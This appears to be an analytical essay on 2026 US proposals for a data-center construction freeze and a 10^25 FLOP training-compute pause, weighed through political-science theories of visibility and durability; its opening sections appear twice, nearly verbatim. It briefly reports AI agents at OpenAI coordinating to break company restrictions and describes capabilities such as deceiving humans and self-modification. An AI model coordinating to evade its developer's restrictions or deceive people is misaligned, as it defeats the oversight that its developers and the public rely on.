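# Public Support for Data-Center Construction Freezes and for Limits on AI Training Compute

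## What a construction freeze and a compute cap each forbid

Governments that want to slow AI development can restrict data centers or the computation used to train models. A construction freeze, or moratorium, is a temporary or open-ended legal ban on building or enlarging data centers. A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Members of the United States Congress proposed both in 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is a lead sponsor of each.

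A construction freeze and a compute cap address different worries, so people who support one may not support the other. People who live near a data center can see and hear it, and may blame it for higher electricity bills. The case for a compute cap rests on the technical argument that larger training runs produce more capable systems, and that sufficiently capable systems could escape human control. It is unclear which would hold up better against a new government, a drive for cheap and plentiful power, or a well-funded industry campaign.

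### Data centers, training runs and FLOP

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The computers sit in metal cabinets called racks. Engineers usually measure a site's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (one megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts). AI sites differ from older ones mainly in density. AI chips draw a lot of power and work best close together, so each rack needs more electricity, and operators often cool the chips with liquid because air cannot carry the heat away fast enough.

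Companies do two kinds of work in data centers, and the two look the same from outside the building. The first is training, which produces a model. Chips run enormous quantities of text, code and images through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually correct those numbers to improve the program's output. A single training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The second is running the finished model to answer users' requests, which continues for as long as there are customers.

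A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Readers can easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. The total is like the number of kilometers a car has traveled, rather than its speed in kilometers per hour.

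There are two common ways to calculate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by the useful speed of each and by the length of the run in seconds. The other counts roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would need about 10^26 FLOP by this rule. Both calculations are simple, but they require figures from the developer's own records.

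### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the freeze bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Its official text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), defines an "artificial intelligence data center" by either its use or its equipment. A site of any size qualifies by use if its operator develops or runs AI models there "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site qualifies by equipment, whatever its computers are doing, if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or has cooling that brings liquid to the individual components or submerges them.

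Read literally, the equipment route would also cover non-AI facilities, such as a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, if the site drew more than 20 megawatts. Adjoining plots under common ownership count as one site, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing a large project among them, but it could still spread capacity across distant towns.

From the day of enactment, the construction or upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed", so the freeze stops half-built projects as well as new ones. The bill has no exception for developers who already hold permits. Many local freezes have to exempt them because of vested rights, the legal protection for projects approved before a new restriction. The ban on upgrading could also cover replacing old chips with new ones in an existing hall, because the bill's definition of a data center includes equipment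 and server racks. The sponsors do not define "upgrading", so a court would probably have to settle its meaning. The bill does not restrict use, and the owner of a finished data center may run it at full power for any work.

The freeze has no end date. It lasts until Congress enacts one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws must also expressly end the freeze. The conditions fall under these heads:

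- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and that spread the companies' wealth among the population.
- Any data center built or upgraded afterwards must not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must receive no government subsidy and must create union jobs, and the affected communities must have the power to approve or reject it.

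Only the last of these conditions concerns buildings. Even if Congress solved every local complaint about noise, water and electricity prices, it would still have to pass a licensing system for AI products and something close to a new settlement between labor and capital to satisfy the bill. The sponsors call the freeze temporary, and formally it is, but the conditions are so demanding that the freeze looks more likely to end through repeal than by meeting them.

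The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill and could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering topics such as water and energy use, emissions, wastewater, noise, wages and jobs, but not what the computers are used to compute. A separate section would ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

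The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, showed no later action as of June. That month Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version; her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, had described the legislation as "all but certain to fail".

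### Caps, thresholds and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Laws and bills mostly use FLOP to set thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has duties such as reporting or testing, and it forbids nothing by itself. California and the European Union already have such laws, and in Congress the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938, would set a threshold too. According to Congress Docket, it covers systems whose developers used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. The Department of Energy would test these systems for dangerous behavior, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A company that complied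 and whose system passed the tests could train as large a model as it liked.

A compute cap would stop the training run itself. Such a cap reached Congress in September 2026 as part of a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on September 3 with a one-page summary and no bill text. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence purely by what a system can do, with no figure in FLOP. The definition covered any system that exhibits, or that someone could easily modify to exhibit, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognition across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

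The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23 and published its text. By then they had narrowed the definition of superintelligence. In their release, which the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so matching people over a broad range is no longer enough. They had also added a compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the section-by-section summary defines "advanced AI", whose development the bill would pause, as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations.

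The bill therefore draws three kinds of line, and only one of them is a compute cap:

- Superintelligence, as defined by capability, would be illegal permanently.
- Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would also be illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.
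- Development at or above 10^25 operations would stop at once, and would stay stopped until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules.

After that the same number would do a different job. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, so 10^25 would turn from a ceiling into a threshold for licensing. The end of the pause would also rest largely with the executive branch. A president friendly to the industry could staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules, whereas a freeze under S. 4214 would bind until Congress legislated again. (The same president could of course neglect to enforce either one.)

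A compute limit can also be applied earlier than a capability limit. A developer knows its planned compute before the run begins, and an inspector can stop the run partway. Testers can establish whether a system exceeds human cognition across most domains only once the system exists, and even then they may disagree. But compute is only a proxy for danger, since a better method may achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

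The bill to ban artificial superintelligence carries far heavier penalties than anything in the freeze bill. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) mentions loss of authorization to operate and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee.

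### One training run under each rule

To illustrate the difference, suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 30,000 chips. Each chip does useful work at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and draws about 1.33 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. These round figures do not describe any particular company's hardware.

- Combined speed: 30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
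- Duration: 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.
- Power: 30,000 × 1.33 kilowatts ≈ 40 megawatts.

| Rule | Run in a hall that already stands | Run in a hall not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze (S. 4214) | Lawful | Cannot happen, since nobody may build the hall |
| Pause at 10^25 FLOP (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Unlawful; the total passes 10^25 on the tenth day | Unlawful |
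| Threshold above 10^26 FLOP (S. 2938) | Lawful; one more day of training would bring federal testing | Same |

Neighbors of the existing hall could not tell this run from any other use of the building, because the same chips would draw about as much power and make about as much noise if they were used for those 96 days to answer customers' questions.

The two rules differ more in smaller and larger cases. A developer with 3,000 of the same chips would need only about 4 megawatts and would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same 96 days. A new hall of that size is far below the 20-megawatt test, so the freeze would apply only if a court decided that this was AI "at scale". The pause would forbid the run outright. The freeze also forbids a new 500-megawatt site that a company builds solely to serve users of finished models. A cap on training does not apply to such a site, so it would give the people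 living nearby no relief.

A freeze limits training in the longer run because it holds down the amount of hardware in the country. How much it limits training depends on what "upgrading" means, which is unsettled. If owners may replace their chips, computing power can keep growing in existing data centers. Even if they may not, a company can move chips from serving customers to training, or train for longer. So I would not consider the freeze effectively a compute cap, though Sanders presents it as a way to slow AI down.

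## What a construction freeze and a compute cap each forbid

Governments that want to slow AI development can restrict data centers or the computation that goes into AI. A construction freeze, or moratorium, legally bars building or enlarging data centers, either temporarily or indefinitely. A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Members of the United States Congress proposed both in 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is a lead sponsor of each.

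Construction freezes and compute caps address different worries, so support for one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. People who live near a data center can see and hear it, and may blame it for higher electricity bills. The case for a compute cap rests on a technical argument that larger training runs produce more capable systems, and that sufficiently capable systems could escape human control. It is also unclear which policy would better withstand a new government, a drive for cheap and plentiful power, or a well-funded industry campaign.

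### Data centers, training runs and FLOP

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The computers sit in metal cabinets called racks. Engineers usually measure a site's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts. AI sites differ from older ones mainly in density. AI chips use a lot of power and work best close together, so each rack needs more electricity, and operators often cool the chips with liquid because air cannot remove the heat fast enough.

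Companies do two kinds of work in data centers, and the two can't be told apart from outside the building. The first is training, which produces a model. Chips pass huge amounts of text, code and images through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually correct those numbers until the output improves. A single training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The second is running the finished model to answer users' requests, which continues for as long as there are customers.

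A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP in an entire training run. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros and 10^26 is ten times as much. Training compute is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second, but it is a total, like the distance a car has traveled.

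There are two common ways to calculate a training run's total compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the useful speed of each and by the length of the run in seconds. The other multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by roughly six, the number of operations per parameter per token. By this second method, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens uses about 10^26 FLOP. Both calculations are simple, but they require figures from the developer's own records.

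### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the freeze bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), defines an "artificial intelligence data center" by either its use or its equipment. A site of any size counts if its operator develops or runs AI models there "at scale", a term the sponsors leave undefined. Whatever its use, a site also counts if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has at least one of two features: the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack, or cooling that brings liquid to the individual components or submerges them.

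Read literally, the equipment route also covers computing unrelated to AI, such as a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting at a site that draws more than 20 megawatts. Adjoining plots under common ownership count as one site, so a developer could not stay under that threshold by splitting a large project among them, but it could still spread capacity over distant towns.

From the day of enactment, the construction or upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed". The words "or proceed" extend the ban to half-built projects. The bill has no exception for developers who already hold permits and might otherwise claim vested rights, the legal protection for projects approved before a new restriction. Replacing old chips with new ones in an existing hall could count as upgrading, because the definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks. The sponsors do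 not define "upgrading", so a court would probably have to settle its meaning. The owner of a finished data center may still run it at full power on any work.

The freeze has no end date. It lasts until Congress enacts one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws must also expressly end the freeze. The conditions fall under these heads:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
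- Workers share in the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and that spread the companies' wealth among the population.
- Any later data center must not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It must receive no government subsidy and must create union jobs, and the affected communities must have the power to approve or reject it.

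Only the last of these conditions concerns buildings. Even if Congress solved every local complaint about noise, water and electricity prices, it would still have to pass a licensing system for AI products and something close to a new settlement between labor and capital to satisfy the bill. The sponsors call the freeze temporary, and formally it is, but the conditions are so demanding that the freeze looks more likely to end by repeal than by Congress meeting them.

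The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill, and could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering topics such as water and energy use, emissions, wastewater, noise, wages and jobs, but not what the computers are computing. A separate section would ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

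The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, showed no later action as of June. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, described the legislation as "all but certain to fail". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June, and her office's release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists nine cosponsors.

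### Caps, thresholds and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Laws and bills mostly use FLOP to set thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has duties such as reporting or testing, and it forbids nothing by itself. California and the European Union already have laws of this type. One example in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938. According to Congress Docket, it covers systems whose developers used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would test these systems for dangerous behavior, and developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

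A compute cap would stop the training run itself. Such a cap reached Congress in September 2026 as part of a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on September 3 with a one-page summary and no bill text. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave no figure in FLOP and defined superintelligence only by what a system can do. A system would qualify if it had, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

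The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23 and published its text. By then they had narrowed the definition of superintelligence and added a compute threshold. In their release, which the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so matching people over a broad range is no longer enough. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the section-by-section summary defines "advanced AI", the systems whose development the bill would pause, by a training total of 10^25 or more operations.

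The bill therefore draws several lines, and only the last of these is a compute cap:

- Superintelligence, by the capability definition, would be illegal permanently.
- Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would also be illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.
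- Development at or above 10^25 operations would stop at once, and would stay stopped until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules.

After that the same number would do a different job. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, so 10^25 would turn from a ceiling into a threshold for licensing. The end of the pause would also rest largely with the executive branch. A president friendly to the industry could staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules, whereas a freeze under S. 4214 would bind until Congress legislated again. (The same president could of course neglect to enforce either one.)

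A compute threshold can also be applied earlier than a capability threshold. A developer knows its planned compute before the training run begins, and an inspector can stop the run partway. Testers can establish whether a system exceeds human cognition across most domains only once the system exists, and even then they may disagree. However, compute is only a proxy for danger, since a better method may achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

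The penalties are far heavier than any in the freeze bill. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) mentions loss of authorization to operate and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets, and reports that the bill remains in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

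### One training run under each rule

A hypothetical training run uses 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 chips. Each chip does useful work at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws about 1.33 kilowatts. These are round figures for illustration and do not describe any particular company's hardware.

- Combined speed: 30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
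- Duration: 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.
- Power: 30,000 × 1.33 kilowatts ≈ 40 megawatts.

| Rule | Run in a hall that already stands | Run in a hall not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze (S. 4214) | Lawful | Cannot happen, since nobody may build the hall |
| Pause at 10^25 FLOP (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Unlawful; the total passes 10^25 on the tenth day | Unlawful |
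| Threshold above 10^26 FLOP (S. 2938) | Lawful; one more day of training would bring federal testing | Same |

Neighbors of the existing hall could not tell this run from any other use of the building, because the same chips would draw about as much power and make about as much noise if they were used for those 96 days to answer customers' questions.

The two rules differ even more in smaller and larger cases. A developer with 3,000 of the same chips would need only about 4 megawatts and would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same 96 days. A new hall of that size is far below the 20-megawatt threshold, so the freeze would apply to it only if a court decided that this was AI "at scale". The pause would forbid the run outright. The freeze would also forbid a new 500-megawatt site built solely to serve users of finished models, but a cap on training would not apply to that site and so would give its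 neighbors no relief.

A freeze limits training in the longer run because it holds down the amount of hardware in the country. How much it limits training depends on what counts as "upgrading", which is unsettled. If owners may replace their chips, computing power can keep growing in existing data centers. Even if they may not, a company can move chips from serving customers to training, or train for longer.

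### Legibility

The example depends on legibility, which is how easily an ordinary person can see what a rule forbids, whom it protects and whether companies are following it.

A construction freeze is easier for the public to understand than a compute cap, but less precise. A resident can grasp "no new AI data centers" without having heard of a 20-kilowatt rack, though terms like "at scale" and "upgrading" leave it unclear exactly which projects the freeze covers. A cap sets an exact number that an engineer can apply, but few voters could guess whether 10^25 operations is a lot.

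A freeze protects identifiable people, namely those who live beside a proposed site or share its electricity grid. S. 4214 also invokes workers and the "future of humanity", but their protection depends on laws that Congress has yet to write. A cap is meant to protect everyone from a catastrophe that has not happened, and if it works, nobody will be able to identify anyone it saved.

The public can check compliance with a construction freeze more easily than with a compute cap. A half-finished building with cranes over it is hard to hide, and a local group can photograph it, though new chips going into an old hall are much harder to spot. A breach of the cap leaves nothing to photograph, so citizens would depend on inspectors with access to chip counts and run logs. With good records, those inspectors might well find the cap easier to police than the freeze. Public visibility doesn't make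 the freeze better at slowing AI, since every developer could comply with it while the 96-day run went ahead.

### The case that advocates make

The sponsors of the freeze argue largely from the dangers of AI itself and treat data centers as a means of controlling it. The findings in S. 4214 open with ten warnings. Nine concern what AI may do to jobs, privacy or human survival, and one concerns a building in Louisiana that the sponsors compare in size to Manhattan. "We need a federal moratorium on AI data centers," Sanders said in the March release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The release presents the freeze as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez cited household costs as well as the larger danger, complaining that construction raises electric bills "in communities across the country".

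The June release from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office repeats the Senate list of safeguards with one change. It refers to "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's office had written of threats to "the future of humanity". The change may mean little, but it does shift the argument toward things voters already worry about.

Outside Congress, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national freeze in October 2025. Mitch Jones, its managing director of policy and litigation, told the Post that people mostly "out of hand dismissed" the idea at first, but by March he saw momentum. Pew Research Center polling had by then found negative views of data centers' effects on energy costs. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied in the same story that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would hurt American competitiveness.

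The argument for the superintelligence bill is about control. Sanders said that when you are racing toward a cliff, "you hit the brakes." In the September 3 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". The release cites recent events, chiefly the discovery in July that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar stressed at the launch that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software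 engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself.

Some people who share the sponsors' concerns disagree with their remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to pursue such agreements with the State Department, but the domestic pause would take effect without waiting for one to be reached.

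The advocates hardly argue for the compute threshold itself. Sanders and Casar did not mention the 10^25 figure in either of the releases presenting their bill to the public.

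## What political science predicts about visible and technical rules

Sanders and Casar may have had good reason to leave the 10^25 figure out of their releases. Political scientists have long argued that the content of a rule shapes the fight over it, so a ban on buildings and a limit on training should attract different supporters and opponents. James Q. Wilson, R. Douglas Arnold, Pepper Culpepper and Eric Patashnik each offer a relevant theory, but they wrote about subjects such as car safety, Medicare and corporate takeovers, so applying their theories to AI takes some guesswork.

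### Who gains and who pays

Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in the last chapter of his book *Political Organizations* and developed it in a volume he edited in 1980. There are four combinations, which a class slide from Stanford GSB (2001) labels as follows:

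- Interest group politics: a few people gain and a few others pay.
- Client politics: a few gain and many pay.
- Entrepreneurial politics: many gain and a few pay.
- Majoritarian politics: many gain and many pay.

People tend to organize when each of them has a lot at stake, while those with little at stake mostly don't, because they will get the benefit or bear the cost whether or not they join in.

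According to *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980), Wilson expected that when one small group gains at another small group's expense, neither dominates permanently. The two groups reach something like a contract, keep trying to renegotiate it, and often go to court. When many people gain at the expense of a few, he expected politicians to take up the cause for publicity and attack an "evil", preferably one they can blame on a company. They have little reason to compromise, because compromise would weaken the moral appeal.

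| Rule | Who mainly gains | Who mainly pays | Wilson's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local freeze | Residents near a proposed site | The developer, the landowner and construction workers | Interest group politics |
| National freeze | Electricity customers, and people near future sites | AI companies, chip makers and builders, then users of AI | Entrepreneurial, turning majoritarian if users feel the cost |
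| Compute cap | Everyone, if it prevents a catastrophe | The few developers that can afford runs above the limit | Entrepreneurial politics |

A developer facing a local freeze can therefore negotiate, because it knows who objects and why. It can offer quieter fans, a wider strip of trees or money for the county. No one can make such a deal with the beneficiaries of a national freeze, because most of them don't yet know that a data center would otherwise be built next to them.

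A national freeze would also slow the growth of computing that ordinary people use, so the burden could spread well beyond the industry. The politics depend on whether voters think they bear that burden. A freeze also has an element of client politics, since owners of finished data centers would face fewer new competitors and could charge more.

A compute cap would leave existing models running, so few people outside the companies would notice any harm at first. But the people who would benefit have no reason to organize for it. Wilson thought that major new policies of this kind needed a dramatic event, unusual leadership, a new political elite or a long build-up of ideas in the media. Sanders is trying to provide that leadership, and he and Casar cite the July incident at OpenAI as the dramatic event.

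Gustavsson doubted that these categories are as clear-cut as they seem. One problem is that whether a policy looks like a benefit depends on the baseline. In Sweden, cutting the tax rate on one band of income from 65 to 60 percent looked like a gift to a few, although they still paid far more than they would have with no income tax. Similarly, a freeze looks like a benefit to residents only if they expect construction. The other problem is that "concentrated" can mean either that the people affected are few or that they are easy to identify. Even if a utility has millions of customers, they can all be found through their bills, so they may be easier to mobilize than their number suggests.

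Wilson's categories also don't determine who wins. Many economists of his time expected regulatory agencies to serve the industries they regulated. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), Wilson read his case studies as evidence against this, partly because the courts had made it easier for outsiders to intervene. The AI industry would not necessarily capture the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose.

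### Tracing a harm to a vote

Members of Congress want to provide concentrated benefits at a diffuse cost, while voters want diffuse benefits. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes, describes this conflict as the puzzle behind Arnold's book *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Part of Arnold's answer is traceability: voters punish a politician when they notice a harm, blame the government for it, and know that the politician voted for the decision that caused it. If any of these conditions is missing, the politician is fairly safe.

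Voters can easily assign this kind of blame for a higher electricity bill. The bill shows an amount every month, and residents who have watched a data center go up can connect the two. Local officials often approve such sites by a recorded vote. Neighbors notice nothing new when a model is trained. The harm that supporters of a cap fear might come years later from a different model, or never, and if it did come, voters might not get the chance to punish anyone.

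The same reasoning applies to repeal. If a new Congress lifted a national freeze, construction would resume in particular towns, and residents could look up how their representative had voted. Lifting a compute cap would have no visible effect, so it should carry less electoral risk. Voting for a cap should also be fairly safe, since few voters would notice its costs. The costs of a freeze are easier to trace, and workers on a half-built site would know whom to blame if S. 4214 stopped the job.

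Traceability also gives opponents of a freeze an obvious strategy, which is to remove the harm. A developer that pays for its own power supply may win over many people who support a freeze because of their electricity bills, without building any less. But this gives people who fear losing control of AI no reason to change their minds.

The theory's main weakness is that voters can be wrong about the harm. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, and charged richer beneficiaries an extra premium of up to $800. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes how opponents falsely claimed that every senior would pay the maximum. Support fell sharply even among poorer seniors, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The IBM Center for The Business of Government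 instead emphasizes that older people objected to paying immediately for benefits they would receive later.

The false claim about Medicare suggests that support for a freeze depends on what people believe about their bills. Electricity prices rise for many reasons, and residents may blame a data center for an increase due more to fuel or storm repairs. After a freeze passed, the industry could blame it for the next increase. The complaint about timing applies more to a cap, which would impose costs now to improve safety later.

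### Quiet politics

Culpepper studies salience, which is how much an issue affects what people do and how they vote, as distinct from what they say when asked. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on corporate control, especially hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. According to a review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted in all four countries, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper attributes this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and thinks campaign donations mattered less.

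One of his cases is a 1997 Dutch committee that was supposed to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and the unions had no seat. It produced forty recommendations, which companies largely ignored. Managers could still count this as a success, because they mainly wanted to keep their defenses against takeovers.

Managers lose this advantage once the public pays attention. In the book's final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

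A compute cap seems well suited to quiet politics. Somebody has to decide whether several short runs count as one, whether to include the computation used to generate training data, and how to estimate a chip's useful speed. Many of the people who know most about these questions work for the companies the cap would restrain, which also hold the records. Officials would probably defer to those companies if voters weren't paying attention. The industry could then accept a cap in principle and weaken it through the definitions.

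A freeze is harder to weaken in this way while people are watching a particular site. Lawyers could still use its vaguer terms, such as "upgrading" and "at scale", to weaken it later. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, when a large majority of voters wanted tighter regulation of banks. Patashnik and Zelizer report that 488 companies, trade associations and other groups disclosed lobbying on the act in the first quarter of 2011. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed.

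Obscurity can protect a rule too. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) discusses research finding that powerful Danish unions also benefited from deals made away from public attention. A compute threshold that only requires a few companies to file reports might survive several governments because nobody dislikes it enough to attack it. A cap that stopped training runs would not have this protection, since the affected companies would strongly oppose it.

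Salience can change, however. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, argue that it is socially constructed rather than inherent in a policy area. Culpepper accepts that this is often true, but he thinks voters in most places care about certain issues, including immigration, trade, executive pay and income taxes. Electricity bills probably belong on that list, but training compute does not. A serious accident could make AI a leading issue, but even voters who demanded action would be unlikely to follow how officials count operations.

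Business can also win when the public is paying attention. Swiss voters backed initiatives on immigration and executive pay that business opposed, but they turned against an inheritance tax after business associations presented it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Companies do worse when they are divided. After the financial crisis, the large British banks facing structural reform each fought mainly for themselves. A cap on training compute might divide developers at the limit from those below it, who would gain time to catch up, and a construction freeze might divide companies with plenty of finished data centers from those still building.

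### What makes a reform last

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) criticize policy analysts for usually asking whether a proposal can pass and rarely whether it will last. They want analysts to consider whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support after enactment. According to the publisher's description of Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk*, the reforms that last break up the set of institutions and interests around the old policy, and new groups come to depend on the change.

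Airline deregulation is the model case of a reform that lasted. In 1978 Congress set a date for abolishing the board that had protected airlines from competition. The airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competing, and several that couldn't adapt merged or closed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was eroded over time. It removed many loopholes, but Congress kept writing tax bills under the same rules, and lobbyists won new loopholes.

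A construction freeze would create few dependents of this kind. Residents would keep what they already had and, with the threat gone, would have less reason to go to meetings. Owners of existing data centers might come to value the freeze because it kept out new competitors, though they would be unusual allies for Sanders. Each year of unmet demand would give landowners, builders, construction unions and customers short of computing power more to gain from repeal. S. 4214's terms for ending the freeze would probably build more support than the freeze itself, because union jobs and a community veto would give organized groups something to defend.

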